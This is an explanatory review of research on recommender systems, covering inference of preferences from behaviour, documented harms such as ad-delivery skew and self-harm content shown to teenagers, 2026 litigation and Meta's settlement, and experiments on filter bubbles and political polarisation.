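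Suppose that Ana would quite like to watch a flood report but swipes past it because she doesn't want the app to show her ten more. The app records a lack of interest, which is wrong about the video but right about the feed she wants. Her swipe is therefore closer to a stated preference than to an ordinary skip, but the app can't distinguish it from the swipe of someone who is bored by floods.

Her behaviour also depends on what she believes about the ranking. If the app announced that it would ignore watch time, she could watch the report without worrying about affecting what the app shows her later. Her data would change even though her tastes had not, and a model trained on the old data would infer her tastes incorrectly from the new data.

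People may be mistaken about how the ranking works. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, observed 68 people using TikTok and analysed donated viewing histories covering 2.65 million videos. Many users think their actions immediately change what they see next, but the researchers found that recommendations did not reflect actions the user had just taken. Someone who stops liking videos because they see no immediate change may be giving up a signal that works more slowly.

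Masood and colleagues note that most of what researchers know about how recommender systems work and interact with users comes from what users report. These reports show that people try to steer their feeds, but not how much of the data in a typical log comes from steering.

### The case for using behaviour anyway

The great advantage of behavioural data is its quantity. Even Kleinberg and colleagues, who criticise relying on it, say that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data. People couldn't answer a question about every video they see, so a platform that used only surveys would have almost no information about how most people react to most videos.

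Data on behaviour also stays up to date. Masood and colleagues found that TikTok users spend much of each day's viewing on a few topics, but these topics change often. If Ana's interests have changed since she told an app about them last month, her viewing log will show the change as soon as she starts watching something else.

Survey answers are also distorted, because people like to make a good impression. Someone may say she wants serious news to seem thoughtful. Agan and colleagues tried to prevent this by not telling participants that the study was about race. When they asked 50 participants to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. Kim and colleagues had people design a feed for an invented user, partly for the same reason. Participants also lose nothing by giving away a coin in an experiment, while watching a video takes time they could have spent on something else.

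Stated and revealed preferences often agree. Posts that people said they wanted to see tended to rank higher in Facebook's News Feed. But in the French job experiments, people gave the lowest ratings to the list that best matched their stated criteria.

Behaviour is still hard to interpret, or even to predict. Masood and colleagues used the content of TikTok videos to predict, with 70% accuracy, whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video. TikTok has far more data and can presumably do better, but the researchers attribute some of the error to randomness in what people do. Watching a tenth of a video is also weak evidence of interest, since it takes only three seconds for a 30-second clip.

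### Inferring why someone clicked

Several proposed fixes still use behavioural data but try to infer why people acted as they did. Zou and colleagues' method of relabelling unwanted viewing has the best test on a live service, although that test measured return visits rather than satisfaction. The method builds on two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, in which respondents commonly reported continuing with items after realising they didn't want them. The researchers asked about concrete situations, such as speeding through a video, to avoid suggesting the answer.

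Other proposals also use return visits. In the model with two selves, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become harder to stop consuming. Milli and colleagues describe a similar idea, a "System 2" recommender that uses the timing of people's return visits to judge whether recommendations serve their considered preferences. But opening an app can be as impulsive as staying on it. Over 70% of participants in the experiment on time limits said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. If people return out of habit, return visits have the same flaw as watch time.

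A platform could also learn what people want by changing its design. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting a reminder to take a break. People who still want more will carry on, while people who are merely hooked get a chance to leave, so it would be a bad sign if many people left. Similarly, if turning on autoplay increased viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip would probably be the more moreish of the two. They base these checks on the model and have not tried them on a real service.

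They also propose asking people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to put down. A few thousand answers could show whether engagement is a safe guide for a certain kind of content. If it is, the platform could keep using its behavioural data for that content. Platforms more commonly use surveys in a different way, by adding predicted answers to the ranking itself.

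Agan and colleagues propose using a small survey to correct the ranking. Suppose people click on 30% of gossip posts and 20% of science posts, but they say they wanted to see only 10% of the gossip and 18% of the science. Clicks then overstate interest in gossip by 20 percentage points and in science by 2. A system could learn to predict this gap for each kind of post and subtract it from its click predictions for everyone, including people who never answered a survey. In this example, the correction would rank science above gossip.

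Their other proposal is to compare actions that take different amounts of thought, which doesn't require asking people what they want. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults, who reported considering some of the things they do online more carefully than others. If people pause on a type of post but rarely do anything more deliberate, such as sharing it, the pause probably overstates their interest. A system could measure that difference and extrapolate from it to what people would choose if they thought carefully. Agan and colleagues tested neither correction. This one also assumes that more deliberate actions are closer to what people want, but someone who takes the trouble to write an angry reply may not want to see another post like it.

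## Which harms to individuals have been shown?

A recommender system with a wrong profile of someone may show her content that upsets her, label her health or politics falsely, or never show her an advertisement for a job she could have had. An accurate profile can also harm her. If she lingers on videos about self-harm, extreme dieting or betting, the system may correctly predict that she will watch more of them and recommend them. More accurate inference would reduce the errors, but it would also make her weaknesses easier to exploit.

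Few studies have changed only the ranking and then measured the effect on people's health. Most of the evidence comes from test accounts, surveys, companies' internal research and lawsuits.

### Inferring health, sexuality and politics

A platform can infer sensitive facts about people without asking for them. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) describes simple models trained on the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model could tell which was which 88% of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican, the figure was 85%. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model relied mostly on less obvious likes.

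Choosing which of two men is gay is easier than labelling every man in a population. Suppose that 5% of men are gay, and that a model of about this quality flags 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 40 of the 50 gay men and 190 of the 950 straight men, so about five in six of the men it flagged would be straight.

*Unveiling and Quantifying Facebook Exploitation of Sensitive Personal Data for Advertising Purposes* (González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2018) estimated that Facebook had assigned at least one potentially sensitive interest to 73% of its users in the European Union. In a Pew Research Center survey of American users, *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), 27% of those whom Facebook had labelled politically said the label was not accurate. Meta later removed many options for targeting advertisements by health, religion, politics or sexual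 orientation. But a ranking model can still learn the same patterns and store them as lists of numbers, with no label to delete.

These studies establish that platforms can make such inferences and have done so. The evidence of how this affects people is mostly individual accounts. In 2018 the American journalist Gillian Brockell described her distress at continuing to see advertisements for baby products after her son was stillborn. The companies had correctly inferred that she was pregnant, but not that the pregnancy had ended. One case can't show how often this happens.

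### Who sees job and housing advertisements

People can also lose out through what a platform doesn't show them. Researchers test for this by buying two advertisements, aiming them at the same audience at the same time, and comparing who sees them. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) used this method on Facebook. The people who saw its advertisements for lumber jobs were 90% male, while those who saw its advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs were 85% female. Both sets of advertisements were aimed at the same audience, so Facebook's predictions of who would respond must have produced the difference.

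Men may be more likely to want or qualify for lumber jobs, which could explain the skew in who saw those advertisements on Facebook. To reduce the effect of differing qualifications, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared advertisements for jobs with similar requirements. One pair advertised delivery work for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. On Facebook, women made up a larger share of the audience for the Instacart advertisement than for the Domino's one. The study did not find the same skew on LinkedIn.

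These audits are strong evidence of unequal delivery because they used real advertisements and real users, but they can't show how many people missed a job as a result. A woman who would have applied to drive for Domino's doesn't know that she missed the advertisement, and the platform has no click from her to record her interest. Even if a model correctly predicts that women click on the advertisement less often on average, it can still deprive her of the chance to apply.

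In 2022 Meta settled a case in which the United States Justice Department alleged that Meta's advertising system discriminated unlawfully in delivering housing advertisements. The company agreed to build a system to narrow the differences in sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it.

### Self-harm, eating disorders and gambling

For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International and two partner organisations tested what TikTok shows to children who seem interested in mental health. They ran more than 30 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts that had signalled this interest were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the volume shown to accounts that had not. Researchers also ran three accounts by hand,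 rewatching mental-health videos that came up. Within 20 minutes, more than half the videos in those feeds were about mental health struggles, and some romanticised or encouraged suicide.

Amnesty repeated the exercise by hand in France for *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), with three accounts posing as 13-year-olds. Within 45 minutes, two of them had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. Like other test accounts, these couldn't show how many children behave this way or how the videos affect them.

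Research inside Meta comes closer to showing harm, because it covered real teenagers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company had surveyed 1,149 teenagers about how they felt after using Instagram, then checked what they had seen over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, 10.5% of what they saw was what Meta called "eating disorder adjacent" content, such as posts that displayed or judged bodies, compared with 3.3% among the other teenagers. Meta's usual screening tools, built to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the content that the researchers considered sensitive for teenagers.

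The study linked people's feelings to their actual feeds, which few outsiders can do. But the researchers said they could not tell whether the feeds caused the feelings or the feelings shaped the feeds. Teenagers who already dislike their bodies may look for such posts, the posts may make them feel worse, or both. The study also could not separate the effect of teenagers seeking out these posts from that of the ranking, which may have shown them more than they were looking for.

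Earlier research from Facebook, which its former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, relied on what people said about themselves. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. These answers are worth taking seriously, but people can misjudge what causes their moods.

The evidence on gambling is thinner, and the best-documented example concerns marketing rather than a feed. The New York Times reported in 2021 that a profile of a recovering addict, a British customer of the betting company Sky Bet, had marked him as someone to "win back" after he stopped gambling. The profile shows how a company can treat an attempt to quit as a lost sale, but one customer's file is little evidence of how often such offers cause relapses.

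### Advertisements that reach teenagers on TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok applies the ban. The act defines an advertisement as something the platform receives money to promote. If a make-up company pays a popular creator to recommend its lipstick but pays TikTok nothing, the video falls outside the ban.

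The researchers ran pairs of automated accounts from Germany for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. One account in each pair gave its age as 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21, and both had the same gender and interest. The accounts watched, liked and saved videos on that interest and skipped the rest. The researchers then used an AI model to sort 7,095 videos, based on three frames from each, into formal advertisements, promotions that creators or brands had labelled, promotions without a label, and ordinary videos.

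In the table, the "match" is the share of creators' and brands' own promotions that fitted the account's interest. The baseline is the share on the same topic among those shown to accounts of the same age with other interests.

| Account | Videos with any advertising | Formal advertisements | Creators' and brands' promotions | Match | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 26.0% | 21 | 148 | 91.9% | 5.6% |
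| Beauty, adult | 22.6% | 6 | 240 | 64.2% | 3.7% |
| Fitness, minor | 5.1% | 0 | 45 | 88.9% | 5.2% |
| Fitness, adult | 22.8% | 301 | 233 | 91.8% | 24.6% |
| Gaming, minor | 5.9% | 7 | 44 | 93.2% | 0% |
| Gaming, adult | 23.7% | 208 | 93 | 88.2% | 0.8% |

The minors' accounts received only 28 formal advertisements. Solarova and colleagues found no consistent profiling in these, which suggests that TikTok was obeying the ban, although 28 is a small sample. The accounts also received 237 promotions from creators and brands. Only 14 of these carried the required label, and 217 of the 237 matched the account's interest.

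The researchers emphasise that this match, measured against the baseline, was five to eight times as strong as the match between adults and formal advertisements. But adults' accounts also got creators' promotions that closely matched their interests, so the comparison does not show that TikTok treats minors unusually. The close match is what one would expect if TikTok ranked sponsored videos like any others, because a feed tailored to someone who likes fitness will contain many fitness videos, some of them sponsored.

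Solarova and colleagues cite research suggesting that adolescents often fail to recognise that advertising is meant to shape their attitudes, and that trust in a favourite creator makes them less critical even when a post is labelled as advertising. The researchers are particularly concerned about the 16-year-old's beauty feed, because other research has linked targeted posts about appearance to poor body image in girls.

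The audit covered only six accounts, because the researchers dropped a fourth pair, focused on politics, whose videos the model classified poorly. For the remaining topics, two researchers checked 113 videos by hand. One agreed with the model's category for 90.3% of them and the other for 88.5%. Errors at that rate couldn't explain a gap of more than 80 percentage points. But results from six new accounts, each focused on one interest, may not hold for teenagers with long histories and several interests.

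### Do TikTok audits give the same answer twice?

Many of the claims about TikTok come from audits that nobody has repeated. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat two studies of how TikTok personalises its feed, which took about nine months of work in total. The code for one study lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code didn't work. Some descriptions left out details such as how long an account should watch a video. The researchers also found that accounts in some earlier set-ups signalled more interest in the wrong content, for instance by watching the videos they were meant to like for less time than the others.

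TikTok had also changed. About one item in 20 was now a livestream, and one in four was an advertisement. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there.

Mosnar and colleagues ran the new audit in early 2025, more than three and a half years after the older of the two earlier studies. They found that watching a video affected recommendations most, whereas the earlier studies had found that following a creator did. In the new audit, two accounts behaving identically had feeds that were only about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the older study.

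Some of the difference may come from a technical fault. When the researchers requested the data that TikTok held on their accounts, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Following may therefore have seemed to have little effect because the system never registered it. The audit of advertisements to minors also used the website, so the system may not have registered its accounts' likes, although it probably registered what they watched.

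The apparent effect of location also depended on how the researchers compared the hashtags on videos in different feeds. Under a strict measure, the effect was very large. A lenient measure counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag or part of one. By that measure, feeds from different countries were about 65% similar, compared with 80 to 90% for feeds from the same country.

Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their tests within a short period and found no significant differences, so an audit can be reliable for the time when it is done. They re-ran studies of personalisation, not of self-harm or eating disorders, so their results don't refute Amnesty's, but they do make it unsafe to quote Amnesty's percentages from 2023 as a description of TikTok today. And if identical accounts get such different feeds, a test with three accounts could easily produce different numbers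 on another day. The evidence for the general mechanism has held up better. Mosnar and colleagues found that just watching certain videos for longer can steer a feed, so a child who never presses "like" could still end up with a feed full of despairing videos.

### Is it the ranking, or using the service at all?

Finding that a feed is full of disturbing videos doesn't prove that it made anyone ill. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population.

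Social media use and life satisfaction can each predict the other. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben et al., 2022) followed more than 17,000 young people in Britain. At certain ages, those who used social media more than they usually did were less satisfied with life a year later. A drop in life satisfaction also predicted heavier use a year later.

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a small share of people. If using a platform worsened the mental health of 2% of teenagers by a full standard deviation, a large amount, and left everyone else unaffected, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, too small for most studies to detect. In a country with ten million teenagers, 200,000 would still be harmed. The surveys are therefore evidence against a large effect on the typical teenager, but not against Amnesty's concern for vulnerable ones.

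Experiments can establish the direction of cause and effect. Before the 2020 American election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid randomly chosen adults to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports that, compared with people who stopped for only one week, their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These gains are small and were measured in adults during a tense campaign.

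These effects also come from giving up the whole service. Someone who leaves Instagram loses the recommendations, but also her friends' photos, the messages, the notifications and the habit of checking her phone. To measure the effect of ranking, researchers have to change only the order or choice of posts while people keep using the service. Milli and colleagues' comparison of Twitter feeds came close, but it measured readers' feelings about individual posts, not depression or self-harm months later.

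### What juries decided in 2026

American courts have had to decide cases without such experiments. On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* says the jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the risks to children, while Fortune (2026) reported that the jury had found the platforms harmful to children's mental health.

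A day later, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. According to Good Morning America, ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question about negligence and failure to warn. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the award as $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

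Both companies rejected the verdict. Meta's spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health was "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). YouTube objected that it was a streaming platform, not a social media site. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported that a judge refused to overturn the verdict. By mid-July both companies had appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

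A jury in such a case hears far more about the plaintiff's life than any survey could collect, but it decides only whether a company failed in its duties to her. A verdict on negligence and failure to warn doesn't show how much the average user suffers, or how much of the plaintiff's harm came from the recommendations rather than notifications, endless scrolling or contact with other users.

TikTok has repeatedly settled instead of facing juries. In June it reached a confidential agreement with a Florida teenager in the second of these test cases, which YouTube had already settled (Stan, 2026, *TikTok settles second addiction case*). In August it was finalising three more settlements (Claims Journal, 2026, *TikTok Finalizing Trio of Settlements in Addiction Litigation*). In September it agreed to pay Alabama $100 million (Moon, 2026, *TikTok will pay Alabama $100 million to settle social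 media addiction lawsuit*). A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be costly and embarrassing, so these settlements are weak evidence of harm.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest case also ended in a settlement. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a 2023 lawsuit in which the states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook in ways that drove excessive use by young people, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13.

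Much of the case therefore concerned what Meta had told the public. In an earlier order, published by FindLaw, the judge let many of the consumer-protection claims go ahead because the alleged campaign of deception would break the states' laws if the allegations were true. She did not decide whether they were true.

The trial opened in California on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled on 26 August. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reported that the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, entered a final judgment the same day. Her approval covered 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The agreement includes 51 attorneys general by California's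 count and 52 by Bansal and Hendrix's. Texas reached a separate agreement, which brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

The main agreement guarantees the states $12 billion and could bring them up to $17.1 billion, according to Bansal and Hendrix. Payments run over ten years. The upper figure applies only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions on teenagers and comparable payments. Some of the restrictions on Meta would then tighten too:

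| For users under 18 | Now agreed | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Block at night | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |

Only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Other claims continue, including those of individuals and school districts.

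Most of these measures limit when or how long teenagers use the apps, rather than what the apps recommend to them. The agreement also leaves infinite scroll in place. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, welcomed the changes but argued that they affect the apps' features and not the underlying system. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the agreement was weaker than what his state had won in court, which included a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors.

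An independent auditor with access to Meta's raw data, internal documents and staff will check whether the company complies. The auditor can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness. Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents and outside researchers are unlikely to see data that could answer many of their questions about Instagram.

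The one term that directly addresses the ranking gives teenagers the option of a feed that isn't personalised. A teenager whose feed keeps showing her posts about dieting could switch to chronological order, though she would still see whatever the accounts she follows post about it. Comparing teenagers who switch with those who don't would be a poor test of the ranking's effect, because those who choose to switch may be the ones already struggling. Meta could test this much better by offering the new feed first to a randomly chosen group and tracking their well-being for several months, but California's list of terms includes no such experiment.

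## Do recommendations narrow or change what people want and believe?

Researchers have run randomised experiments on how recommendations affect political views, but such experiments are missing for teenagers' health. They switched the ranking on or off for randomly chosen users, or changed what it promoted, and then surveyed those users about their views. The results seem to contradict each other, partly because people use "filter bubble" for several different claims.

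### Four claims that need different evidence

A recommender could narrow what one person sees, for instance by showing Ana only cooking videos. It could make different people's choices more alike. It could also change Ana's tastes, so that she still picks cooking videos when nobody recommends them, or change her political views.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Less variety for one person | People with recommendations choose from a narrower range than similar people without them |
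| Less variety across people | The choices of a whole group concentrate on fewer items |
| A lasting change in taste | After the recommendations stop, people offered the same options still choose differently |
| A change in political attitudes | People randomly assigned to different feeds answer survey questions differently |

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. For example, someone could read only one side's posts for years without changing her views. Radicalisation is a stronger version of the last claim, in which recommendations move people from moderate to extreme views. Extreme videos in someone's viewing history don't show that this happened, because she may have gone looking for them.

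### Variety for one person and across people

Suppose four friends each watch videos on a different topic: cooking, football, gardening and chess. If a recommender gets all four to watch cooking and football instead, each person now watches two topics instead of one, but the group as a whole watches only two instead of four.

Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found a similar effect in data from a randomised experiment with more than 1.1 million users of a large North American retailer. Compared with no recommendations, collaborative filtering concentrated total sales on fewer products. Individual shoppers' purchases could still become more varied, because recommendations led people to explore new products, but different shoppers often explored the same kinds. Niche products sold more, but popular ones gained even more, so niche products lost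 market share.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) found the reverse on Spotify. The experiment compared podcast recommendations based on a person's music history with a list of podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. It reduced the variety of each person's listening by 11.5% and increased variety across listeners by 6.0%.

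The comparison groups may explain much of the difference. On Spotify, people without personalisation saw the same popular podcasts as everyone like them, so almost any personal list would make listeners' choices differ more from one another. The retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations. An experiment on a German news site also found that personalisation reduced variety.

Ranked social feeds may also narrow people's attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model of retweeting to estimate that a chronological feed would spread people's retweets more evenly over the influential accounts they already retweet. Ranking concentrates those retweets on accounts that similar users favour.

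The best measurements of political variety in what people see come from Facebook. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined the feeds of active adult US users in mid-2020. For the median user, 50.4% of what they saw came from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% came from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. These sources also post non-political content, such as holiday photos, and only about 7% of the median user's feed was explicitly political. The figures can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of people's choice of friends.

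### Does YouTube lead viewers to extremes?

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the effect of recommendations from that of viewers' own choices. They took 125 real viewing histories from 2021 and 2022, each 120 videos long. Most contained a lot of far-right content, unlike those of typical YouTube users. Four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos of each history, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One account then watched the rest of the history. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar and one took a random video from the homepage.

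On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a long far-right history.

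This is good evidence against a strong pull towards extremes in those years, but it doesn't cover the period before 2019, when YouTube substantially changed its recommender. The method probably overstates how much the recommendations moderate people's viewing, because the researchers seem to have classified viewers by all 120 videos and so picked the heaviest partisans partly for what they watched in the second half. Real histories also include videos that were recommended, so they don't show only what people would have chosen alone.

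In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied people, because automated accounts have no opinions to change. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos, and gave some participants politically slanted recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the slanted recommendations had limited effects on policy views. But participants used an unfamiliar site only briefly, so the experiments are a weak test of what years of watching might do.

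### Experiments on people's own feeds

Several field experiments have changed the political content in people's normal feeds. Academics ran some of them with Meta during the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. In another experiment, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds.

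Other teams worked without the platforms' help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use one of X's two feeds (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feed (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Stray, Baker and colleagues used an extension to test five new rankings on three platforms (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

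Several of these experiments measured affective polarisation, which is how much more people dislike the other party than their own. Researchers often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

| Experiment | Users | Length | Change to the feed | Main effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | None detected |
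| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months, 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Guess's reshare experiment | 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months, 2020 | No reshared posts | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 on X | 7 weeks, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | Views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 on X | 7 weeks, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | None detected |
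| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 on X | 7 days, 2024 | Fewer hostile political posts | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 on X | 7 days, 2024 | More hostile political posts | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X | 6 months, 2024–25 | Five rankings meant to improve political content | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

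The user counts include the comparison groups. The counts for the two experiments Guess led come from Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

### Turning the ranking off

Facebook and Instagram users who were switched to chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. According to the researchers' press release, published by Scimex as *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, the ranked-feed group spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user, and the chronological-feed group spent 37% more than that average.

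Replacing Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one made no detectable difference to political attitudes over three months. The chronological feed contained 43% less uncivil content, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. The experiment can't show that each of these changes was harmless, because the last two might have cancelled out any benefit from the first.

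Nyhan and colleagues made a more specific change, cutting the share of content from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Most of the replacement content came from sources that leaned neither way, so people didn't see much more from the other side. Participants also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts that remained.

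Removing reshared posts cut the share of political news in people's Facebook feeds by more than half, according to Scimex. It also reduced their knowledge of the news. Guess attributes this to reshared posts coming more often from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones. Polarisation and other political attitudes didn't change significantly.

Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the chronological-feed experiment, so the comparison group didn't see Facebook's ordinary feed the whole time. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, found that the company later made news less visible, so the 2020 results may not apply to its feed today.

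### Turning the ranking on

Gauthier and colleagues could test the effect of switching feeds in both directions because about a quarter of their participants already used X's chronological feed. When those participants switched to the ranked feed, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change, even though that part of the experiment was three times as large.

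The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. People who were new to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. People who leave the ranked feed still follow the accounts they found there, so posts from those accounts continue to appear in their chronological feed.

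This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, since turning off a ranking doesn't undo years of following the accounts it promoted. But people who had chosen the chronological feed on X may differ from other users in ways that make them easier to influence. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

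X's tilt to the right predates Elon Musk's purchase of the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used data from a Twitter experiment in which nearly two million active accounts kept a chronological feed. Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The researchers measured which posts spread but not whether readers changed their minds.

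### Moving hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues left most of the ranking unchanged. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. For one group, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. For another, it added flagged posts that agreed with the person's politics, raising exposure by 23%.

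The two changes had opposite effects of similar size, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although each estimate was imprecise. The increase in warmth could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Users shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in a survey after the experiment. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they don't know how long the change in warmth lasted.

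Stray and colleagues' experiment suggests that such effects can last if the new ranking stays in place. Some of their five rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, while others added news or posts likely to interest both parties. On average, the rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The estimated effect of each was a reduction, but only two were individually distinguishable from chance. One of these two rankings promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

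American affective polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees would undo roughly two and a half years of that rise. The rankings also led people to report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence.

### Why the results differ

Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation in 2020, while Stray and colleagues found a small effect in 2024. These results are compatible. The 2020 experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one found in 2024.

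X's ranking changed people's opinions on current issues but not how they felt about the parties. Opinions on a new court case are probably easier to shift than a decades-old dislike of the other party. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party, but they targeted the posts most likely to stir up those feelings, while X's chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps hostile posts from accounts the user follows.

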